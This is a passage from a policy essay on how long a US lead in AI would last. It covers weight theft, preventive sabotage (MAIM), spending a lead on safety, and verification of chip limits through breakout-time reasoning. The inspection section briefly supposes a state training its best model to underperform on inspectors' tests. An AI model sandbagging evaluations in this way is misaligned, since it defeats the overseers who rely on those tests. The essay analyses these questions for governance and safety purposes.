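$$t=\frac{L\,r_2}{r_2-r_1}$$

months after the leader started. With a six-month lead and a follower that builds twice as fast, that is 12 months. If the follower builds three times as fast, it is nine.

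How long an American lead lasts would depend partly on whether the decisive product is hardware or software, because China's manufacturing output is nearly twice America's but the United States has more chips. If the product were a new kind of drone, a six-month American lead in design might last only about a year on the battlefield. If it were software, such as AI systems that find and repair security flaws, a copy of the model would not be enough for China, because with a seventh of the compute it could run only about a seventh as many copies.

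Governments also differ in how fast they adopt new technology. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with senior national security leaders, describes three main ways AI could affect the balance of power. One is through the ability to understand and adapt to a changing environment. An army that takes two years to approve a new system gets nothing from a six-month lead.

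A lead could still last if it helped the leader extend it. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) models two competing economies to find when a gap in AI grows and when it closes. The leader's better technology encourages wider use, and developers learn from that use how to improve it. The profits also pay for more hardware. Meanwhile, the follower copies and invests. Sytsma finds that if the feedback is strong enough, even a modest lead can compound into extreme economic dominance without self-improving AI.

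A modest change in the rates of feedback and copying can determine whether a lead grows or shrinks. As a simplified example, suppose the leader is 10% ahead. If feedback adds 30% to the gap each year and copying removes 20%, the gap grows to 26% in ten years. If the two rates are swapped, it shrinks to 3.5%.

Sytsma's model assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly and that both sides can deploy it reliably, so it shows what could happen rather than what is likely. But the route it describes is plausible for a lead of a few months, because the leader would only have to earn and reinvest more, without having to finish a decisive project before its rival caught up. The follower would usually have years to respond, though, and in the simulations it does much better if it intervenes while the gap is still small.

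### Stealing the model

If the follower steals the leader's **model weights**, the files that contain a trained model's internal numbers, it can skip all the work of copying, because it can run the finished model on ordinary AI servers. By contrast, when Soviet spies brought home plans for a bomb, the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and factories before it could make one.

A model's weights are large, but a thief could still copy them over a network. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K3, takes up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. Copying it at a gigabit per second would take a little over six hours. If the developer limited all outgoing traffic from those servers to one megabyte per second, copying it would take 32 days, giving the security team a much better chance of noticing.

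Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025, along with other protections for its most capable models. Its security standard at the time explicitly did not cover attacks by state-sponsored programmes that specifically targeted the company. That fits AI companies' rating of about two or three on the five-level security scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which lists 38 ways to steal a model, from exploiting unknown software flaws to bribing employees.

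A company also can't wait to improve its security until it has a model worth stealing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a company is very unlikely to reach security level four or five through a few months of quick fixes. If they are right, a company that discovered it had a decisive model might take longer to secure that model than its lead lasts.

Known incidents show weaknesses in AI companies' security. None of the best-known ones involved a state stealing the weights of a leading closed model, though such a theft might never become public. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites both a 2023 breach at OpenAI, which exposed details of its AI development, and the leak of Meta's LLaMA model that year. Meta had already shared LLaMA with outside researchers, so the leak is weak evidence of how well companies guard their most secret models.

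A state that stole the leader's model would still have only its own chips, and would not necessarily know how the leader trained the model. If the leader released a better model six months later, its lead would return unless the thief could steal that one too. The damage would last longer if the stolen model could do AI research, because the thief could then start improving it. After that, the side with more compute might progress faster.

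### If the follower attacks first

A follower that expects to lose everything could also try to destroy the leader's project before it succeeds, which is the most dangerous form of the commitment problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that sabotage or a missile strike could stop work at a data centre almost immediately, and that no country can currently rule out such an attack by a powerful rival.

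RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) argues that a state considering a preventive attack has to weigh what it would lose by waiting against the downsides of attacking and how much an attack would achieve. Attacking makes little sense if the rival could rebuild in three months, or if the likely response were nuclear war. It becomes more attractive if leaders expect a large and permanent loss of power, whether or not that expectation is correct.

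That makes misjudgement a serious danger. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) considers whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before anyone has artificial general intelligence or from the speed of the race itself. The two could easily make each other worse, since a fast race gives governments less time to find out what an ambiguous sign means.

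In the 1940s the leader, the United States, was the side with a reason to attack. According to Gordin, the Soviet Union benefited from hinting that it already had the bomb, because this might deter an American strike. After its first test in August 1949, it benefited from saying nothing, since news of the test might provoke a strike before it could build more bombs. A state behind in AI could have the same reasons to exaggerate its progress and later hide it, so neither its claims nor its silence would be good evidence of how far it had progressed.

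*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of attack as a deterrent. Under **mutual assured AI malfunction**, or MAIM, any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They would begin with spying and covert interference, such as degrading a training run, and could move on to open cyberattacks and finally to bombing data centres. If every state expected this, none would have much reason to make the attempt. The paper also recommends agreeing on the steps of escalation in advance and building data centres away from cities.

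The most common criticism, which Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney make in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), is that a state can't reliably see how close its rival is. The atomic case supports them. If an American president had wanted to strike a year before the first Soviet bomb and had trusted the CIA's most probable date for it, the strike would have come in mid-1952, nearly three years after the Soviet test.

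The United States detected the test only five days later, when an aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on its filters. The detection system had raised 111 earlier alarms, all from natural causes such as earthquakes. But it could only detect a bomb that had already exploded, whereas MAIM requires a state to act before its rival succeeds. Training a model releases no such dust, and although a very large data centre is visible from space, its roof looks the same whether the chips inside are answering customers' questions or improving the next model.

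Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that bombs can't destroy ideas. Software and chips would keep improving after an attack, and eventually a dangerous project wouldn't need a giant data centre. If software efficiency tripled every year, a project that needs a million chips today would need about 111,000 in two years and 12,000 in four, which would make it much easier to hide. They conclude that MAIM could slow the most advanced projects for a while but probably couldn't stop them permanently.

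They also worry about escalation. The proposal treats physical attacks as a last resort, but a leading project could use its own AI to find and fix security flaws until cyberattacks no longer worked. Its rivals would then have to choose between accepting defeat and bombing the project.

These criticisms make MAIM a poor foundation for long-term stability, but even an unreliable threat could make a short lead less useful. A leader that fears sabotage has to use part of its lead to set up guards and backups and keep its work secret. The secrecy makes its rivals less certain how much time they have, and Sytsma's result about early intervention gives them a reason not to wait for better evidence.

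### Spending the lead on safety

The leader can also use its lead to slow down and make its AI safer. Many researchers worry about **misalignment**, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. A company with a rival close behind may feel unable to stop and investigate, while one that is six months ahead could pause for three months and still be ahead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that if a race makes AI develop twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. Researchers therefore learn less before AI reaches each new level of capability, even if their number stays the same.

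Supporters of racing reply that safety research needs advanced models, both to study and to help with the work. That is a better argument for delaying a pause than for never pausing. If AI systems could do safety research ten times as fast as people, a three-month pause would produce as much research as people could do in two and a half years. The same pause today would produce much less. The risk is that the developer would be relying on AI systems while still trying to establish whether they could be trusted.

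*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, sorts plans by how much time is available.

| Plan | Who is willing to slow down | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | The main states, under a strong international agreement | Perhaps 10 years |
| B | The US government, which makes gaining lead time a top priority | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading company, without much government help | 2–9 months |
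| D | A small group of employees at a company that won't slow down | Almost none |

The lead in Plan C is one company's lead over every less careful competitor, including those in its own country. The current American lead over China of six to eight months seems to fit the plan, but it is a national lead. Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models are roughly level, so if Anthropic paused for six months on its own, OpenAI could keep going. To use the national lead, the two companies would have to slow down together, either voluntarily or because the government made them.

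A government would also have to choose between uses of its lead, because it can't use the same months twice. If the United States is six months ahead and a plan to secure an advantage over China takes two, at most four months are left for safety. A government that expects a lead to be decisive will be reluctant to give up any of it. It may also fear that China will steal the model during a pause for safety work.

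Abiri, a law professor, argues that states are giving up safety for leads that don't last. Governments put off regulation, hoping to win first and deal with the risks later, but their rivals do the same and everyone ends up less safe. Abiri's evidence includes a public leaderboard on which the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Abiri also cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found no sign that export controls had reduced innovation.

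The leaderboard figures are percentages, so they are weak evidence of the lead in months. But Epoch recorded lags of 4 to 14 months, which supports Abiri's main claim because it means the United States has not kept any general capability to itself for long.

The same record also shows that by the time China matched an American model, the United States had a better one, which Abiri's argument leaves out. A leader can therefore stay ahead for years even if each individual advantage disappears within months. A state can rely on such a lead if it only wants to have the best model at any given time, but not if it needs exclusive use of one capability for two years.

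Abiri accepts that giving up safety rules might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits. So the disagreement is partly about what a government could do with the time, and the atomic monopoly suggests that it is easy to expect too much. The disagreement is also about how much of the lead the rules would use up. A month of safety testing would leave five months of a six-month lead, while a thief who copied the weights could erase most of it in a day. A government that wanted to protect its lead would therefore gain more from better security than from skipping the tests.

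## Which measure could an agreement between the two states use?

An agreement could limit how many chips each state has, or how many months ahead one of them may be. Chips are much easier to count, but one state can have a large advantage even if both have the same number. Lead time is closer to what each government fears, but neither could verify it without seeing the other's secret models. The most workable approach is for inspectors to count chips and for negotiators to set the chip limits based on how long a state that broke the agreement would need to gain a dangerous lead.

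We can judge any measure by four tests. The other state must be able to check it, and cheating must be difficult. The measure must change slowly enough for inspectors to keep up. It must also reveal a shift in power before it happens, because the commitment problem arises when one state expects to fall behind.

### What inspectors could check

AI chips are expensive physical objects, and a frontier project needs many thousands of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that intelligence agencies and police find existing chips by combining sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* estimates that a joint American and Chinese system could find 98.5% of them. If the world has about 20 million H100-equivalents, the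 missing 1.5% would be 300,000, less than a fifth of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

To check a lead in months, inspectors would have to test each side's best models, including unreleased ones. Companies already use new models for weeks before releasing them, and a government could keep a model secret for much longer. It could hide the files on a few disks and show inspectors an older model, or train its best model to do badly on the inspectors' tests. Even honest governments would argue about which tests to use, since that choice alone can change the estimated lead by months.

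A limit on lead time would also encourage both sides to hide progress. The leader would want to appear less far ahead, and a follower with a right to catch up would want to appear further behind. A limit on chips encourages hiding too, but a data centre is harder to hide than a file. A state could more easily get around the limit by buying chips such as the H20, which count for little in H100-equivalents but run models well.

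Chip counts also change fairly slowly, whereas a measured lag can drop by months on the day a company releases one model. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and that the fastest plan for one at gigawatt scale allows 12 months. Inspectors who counted chips every three months would rarely miss a big change in the total. But a company can move chips from customers to research within weeks, so inspectors would also need to check how each side uses its chips.

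Chips therefore do better on the first three tests. The fourth is harder, and both measures can fail it.

### The freeze paradox

Suppose Northland is six months ahead of Southland, and both stop all AI development on 1 January. A year later their models are unchanged, but Northland reached Southland's level 18 months ago, so the backward-looking lag has tripled. If the agreement allowed a lead of at most nine months, Northland would have broken it in April without any further AI development.

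The forward-looking lag is no more useful here, because Southland will never reach Northland's level while both obey the freeze. Negotiators could instead divide the gap in capability by the pace of progress before the freeze, which would keep the lead at six months throughout the freeze. This removes the paradox, but it still doesn't show how quickly a state could cheat.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a freeze in which the follower starts six months behind and each side's compute doubles every six months, though neither may use it to improve its models. If the follower secretly restarts its research, the longer the freeze has lasted, the less time it needs to catch up with the frozen leader, because it has more chips.

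| Months into the freeze | Backward-looking lag | Gap at the old pace | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months | 6 months | 12.0 months |
| 12 | 18 months | 6 months | 8.6 months |
| 24 | 30 months | 6 months | 5.7 months |

The backward-looking lag makes the leader look safer every month, while the time it would have to respond to cheating falls by half. In the first row, catching up takes twice as long as the lag because Gan assumes that the follower makes 81% of its initial progress by learning from the leader. The follower slows down as it gets closer because it has less left to learn. The scenario is invented, but whatever numbers are used, a later breach goes faster if chips accumulate during a freeze.

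A milder version of the paradox affects proposals to slow AI down without stopping it. If both states halved their pace and the gap in capability stayed the same, the lag in months would eventually double. Someone looking only at the lag might conclude that the slowdown had favoured the leader.

### Equal chips, unequal progress

The input ratio in Gan's freeze stays constant because both states' stocks of compute grow at the same rate, so it gives no warning of the buildup either. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains that if a shortage of compute would otherwise have kept self-improving AI slow, a pause that lets chips accumulate could make a later burst of progress much faster than it would have been without the pause.

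A fixed ratio can also be unfair from the start. If software efficiency grows by a factor of $s$ a year and the follower's methods are $d$ years behind, the follower needs

$$s^{d}$$

times the leader's compute to have as much effective compute. With efficiency tripling every year and a lag of six months, that is $3^{0.5}$, or about 1.7 times. If self-improving AI raised the growth to a hundredfold a year, the follower would need $100^{0.5}$, or ten times the leader's compute.

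Under an agreement that gave Northland and Southland equal numbers of chips, Southland would have about 58% of Northland's effective compute in the slow case and 10% in the fast one. Southland could not close the gap by buying more chips, because the agreement would forbid that. A 1 to 1 ratio of chips would therefore preserve the leader's advantage, which grows with the pace of research even if the software lag never changes.

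Negotiators could allow Southland 1.7 times as many chips, but to set a fair ratio they would have to know the software lag in months, which is the measure inspectors find hardest to check. They would also have to revise the ratio whenever the pace changed or Southland learned one of Northland's methods.

### Limits chosen for the time they buy

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran combined the two kinds of measure. Iran's **breakout time** was the time it would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) reports that it was a matter of weeks when the talks began. American negotiators had instructions to raise it to a year and keep it there for at least a decade.

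Inspectors can't see a breakout time, so the deal limited things they could count. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, and engineers measure the work in separative work units, or SWU. Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* estimates that one bomb's worth takes about 4,000 SWU, starting from natural uranium, and that each of Iran's basic centrifuges did about 0.79 SWU a year. The deal let Iran operate 5,060 of them, which gives a breakout time of

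$$\frac{4{,}000}{5{,}060\times0.79}\approx1\text{ year}.$$

The roughly 9,000 centrifuges that Iran had been running could have done the same work in 6.8 months.

Limiting centrifuges would not have been enough, because Iran also had a stockpile of low-enriched uranium, which had already gone through most of the enrichment needed for a bomb. Enriching enough of it for one bomb would have taken only about 955 separative work units (SWU), so even 5,060 centrifuges could have done it in 2.9 months. One bomb would have used about 1,053 kilograms of this material, and Iran had 8,306 kilograms. The deal therefore capped the stockpile at 300 kilograms. According to Defense One, negotiators could have allowed more uranium and fewer centrifuges, or the reverse, and kept the same breakout time.

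The breakout time under the Iran nuclear deal depended on which centrifuges the negotiators counted. The Belfer Center objects that the deal left Iran's dismantled centrifuges in storage at the same site, and thinks Iran could plausibly have reinstalled them all within 45 days. With all 15,000 basic centrifuges running, the breakout time would have fallen to three months or less. Chips that a state switched off and stored would raise the same problem.

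The limits also had end dates, which the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* gives as ten years for the centrifuges and 15 for the stockpile. The United States left the deal in 2018, before either limit expired, and Iran later exceeded the limits. A well-chosen measure can show whether each side is complying, but it can't keep either side in the agreement.

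Export controls are another precedent for aiming at a length of time. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted what they sold to the Soviet bloc, partly to keep its military technology years behind theirs. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, called for "as large of a lead as possible" in the most important technologies, such as advanced chips. For these technologies he rejected a "sliding scale" similar to the Cold War approach, under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

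These controls are a weaker precedent than the Iran deal because the leader imposed them without the follower's consent. Sullivan's change also made them less suitable as a basis for agreement, because it replaced a lead that two governments could negotiate, such as two years or four, with one "as large as possible". The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty is a precedent for using a ratio instead. It held American, British and Japanese battleship tonnage to 5 to 5 to 3 and set no target in time.

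### A limit on chips, worked out from months

An AI agreement could copy the Iranian calculation. Let $W$ be the amount of research a state would have to do to gain a dangerous lead, and $K$ the number of chips it could use. Its breakout time is $W/K$. If the other side needs $D$ months to detect a breach and $A$ months to answer it, the limit on chips has to satisfy

$$\frac{W}{K}>D+A.$$

In other words, any lead that a cheater could build before the other side responds has to be too short to be dangerous.

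Suppose both governments agree that Northland would need 12 million chip-months of research, the work of one million chips for a year, to gain a dangerous lead. Inspectors would need two months to find a secret project, and Southland would need two more to restart its own research. If the agreement allows Northland two million chips, its breakout time is six months, two months longer than the four needed to find the project and restart Southland's research.

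Southland's software is six months behind. With efficiency tripling every year, Southland would need 1.7 times as much compute for the same research, or about 21 million chip-months. It could have 3.5 million chips and still need six months to finish. The agreement would make the two states' breakout times equal, and the follower would get more chips because its software is worse.

The example also shows why AI is harder to limit than uranium. The work needed to enrich the uranium stays at about 4,000 SWU, but better software reduces the number of chips needed for a given piece of AI research. If software efficiency tripled every year, Northland's breakout time would fall from six months to four in less than five months, eliminating the margin. If efficiency grew a hundredfold every year, this would take about one month. To keep the original breakout time, negotiators would have to restrict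 research into better software or keep lowering the limit on chips, to a third of its original level after one year even at the slower rate.

Theft would upset the agreement faster. If Southland stole Northland's methods, its 3.5 million chips could do the research in 3.5 months, less than the four months Northland needs to respond. Inspectors would still find the permitted number of chips. An agreement that gives the follower extra chips to make up for worse software therefore rewards it for stealing the leader's.

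Also, nobody knows $W$. Physicists can calculate the work needed to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, but estimates of Iran's breakout time before the deal still differed. The Belfer Center put it at four to five months, partly because it also counted 1,000 more advanced centrifuges. Estimates of how much a self-improving AI could achieve in a few months differ far more. Cautious negotiators could assume a low $W$, but that would make the limit on chips stricter and more expensive for both sides.

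These problems are serious, but the hybrid makes them visible because negotiators would have to state how fast they think software is improving and how quickly they could respond. With a fixed ratio, they could sign without discussing either and find out later that the limits no longer protected anyone.

### How much inspection would be enough

Inspectors would not have to catch every breach. In an example with invented payoffs, Gan gives each state 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats without being answered in time. A cheater that the inspectors catch ends up in the race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection, $q$, satisfies

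$$1.0\,q+3.2\,(1-q)\le2.5,$$

which means a $q$ of at least 32%. A state that tried anyway would still succeed about two times in three, so a government that feared a single breach would want much more inspection than this.

As chips accumulate and the time to respond shrinks, inspectors must inspect more often to keep the same chance of catching a breach in time. Eventually the inspections cost more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's main example, this happens after almost 19 months. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement can last nearly 32 months, and if they cost twice as much, neither state would sign it. A two-month delay in responding shortens the agreement from 19 months to 11. A verified promise to do equal amounts of safety research extends it from 19 months to more than 25, because it makes keeping the agreement more valuable.

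Gan also finds that an agreement is harder to keep when the states are closer to equal. At the start of the freeze, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up if it has a small fraction of the leader's compute, but only 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader. Deterring the follower with equal compute therefore takes about 2.7 times as much inspection.

The model also gives a rate for converting between compute and months. The leader needs almost seven months' warning for the agreement to work at the start. If the follower can't copy the leader, its lag has to be at least as long as the table shows.

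| Follower's compute, as a share of the leader's | Lag needed for about seven months' warning |
|---|---|
| Equal | 11.6 months |
| Half | 7.3 months |
| A quarter | 4.9 months |

These combinations have very different ratios and lags but the same breakout time, so they give the leader the same amount of warning. Breakout time is therefore the better basis for calling two situations equivalent.

If two states are exactly level, neither has to fear an existing lead, but any secret progress puts the cheater ahead at once. An agreement between them can therefore work only if a small lead isn't dangerous. In the model, they could keep an agreement for about a year if a decisive lead took 12 months of full-speed progress, but they could never start one if six months were enough.

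Gan's main example may be stricter than it needs to be, because it treats the leader as having lost as soon as the follower overtakes the frozen models. In the model, even if the follower cheats for the whole 36-month pause, the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level of AI first. The breach is therefore decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead, and the atomic monopoly suggests this is difficult.

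### What the proposals would limit

Most detailed proposals from 2025 and 2026 limit compute, and several also restrict research. Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs that use more than $10^{24}$ calculations, about a quarter of what it took to train DeepSeek's R1. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ would need approval, and nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility.

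This is the same absolute limit for both states, so it is neither a ratio nor a lead time. Scher and colleagues accept that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead", because the United States could no longer use its extra chips to train larger models. But people could go on using existing models, so the United States would presumably keep the better ones it already has.

Scher and colleagues calculate that if algorithms keep improving threefold a year, inspectors would have to monitor clusters a third as large each year to guard against the same capability. Eventually they would have to monitor home computers. The agreement therefore also bans research that would make general AI models more capable. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives the same reason for such bans, which is that progress through data and algorithms would continue if an agreement controlled only compute.

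Checking what researchers are working on is much harder than counting chips. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They also acknowledge that leaving existing chips in place may make breakout time too short. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could lengthen it to a decade or more, but the world would lose the use of today's AI.

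Finke also assumes a cap on training compute, which the parties would raise in steps as AI became safer to develop. The paper takes an American lead of about seven months as given and doesn't try to remove it. It proposes that a state give four months' notice before leaving the agreement, because that is the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. The others would then have time to stay ahead of a country outside the agreement that had just bought enough chips to catch up.

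The most ambitious proposal is Plan A, the scenario in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which recommends how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Gan's summary, the two states make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each declares its compute, and training takes place only in data centres that inspectors have audited.

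Plan A comes closest to parity in capability. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, lists keeping capability levels comparable across countries among the plan's principles. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes several companies in several countries "scaling slowly and safely" together. The plan also makes research public, which should reduce software leads because followers can read the leader's methods.

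Plan A lets compute grow, so it has to deal with the risk that a state will break the agreement when it already has a large stock of chips. It proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each state can disable the other's chips. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and American chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. China would put its data centres in Canada. If this worked, each state could respond to a breach almost immediately, so both could safely keep many more chips. Friedman replies in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a state might instead be tempted to seize or sabotage the vulnerable data centres first, or to destroy them in response to a false alarm.

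A deal could also put most of the restrictions on the leader. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which an American company has automated nearly all remote work, the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips, and China threatens war. Under the deal, China would mainly verify that American development was slow, and might receive the previous generation of American models in return. That exchange would limit lead time without anyone having to measure it. If the United States handed over each model when it finished the next, China would never be more than about one generation behind.

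### What each government would object to

American critics object mainly to giving up a lead. Anthropic argues in an essay on AI leadership in 2028 that the United States and its allies already have the advantage and mostly need to avoid helping China catch up. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that slowing everyone else down benefits China on net because China is behind. It also argues against treating AI like a weapon that inspectors can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose technology and the competition is over industrial inputs.

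The same chip that runs a hospital's software can also be used for weapons research, so a limit on chips would hurt the civilian economy far more than a limit on warheads does. But if the two states are competing over inputs such as compute and chip factories, inspectors could count them.

R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* recommends talking to China without signing anything. It warns that a state could leave an agreement and build freely while its former partners were still holding back, or stay in and cheat secretly. Notice periods address the first danger and inspections the second, but both work only if the other states can respond in time. This objection therefore supports choosing limits by breakout time, unless no limit could leave enough time to respond.

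China would have different complaints. A freeze at today's levels would leave it with a seventh of the American compute and models six to eight months behind. Friedman expects that Beijing would see an agreement preserving the American lead as containment, and that Washington would reject one that let China catch up. Inspections would reveal more American secrets, since the United States has more to hide, but China might worry more that a list of its data centres would help the United States find smuggled chips or choose targets.

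The hybrid doesn't avoid this conflict. In the worked example, equal breakout times gave Southland 1.7 times as many chips as Northland. The United States has seven times as many as China, so it would have to switch off most of its chips or let China build many more. An American government could accept equal breakout times only if it valued protection from a Chinese breach more than its current lead. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* argues that the side falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal, so American interest might grow if China were catching up.

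The official talks are far from any of these proposals. The Center for American Progress (2026) urged the two governments to use their September dialogue to discuss moderating the speed of AI development, but did not expect a treaty. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how November's understanding on military decisions will work.

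Under the September agreement, the two governments will also have a channel for AI incidents (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), which may be more useful for a future limit. If such a channel helped the states in the worked example clear up a suspected breach in one month instead of two, they could keep the same two-month margin with a breakout time of five months instead of six. Northland could then have 2.4 million chips instead of two million.
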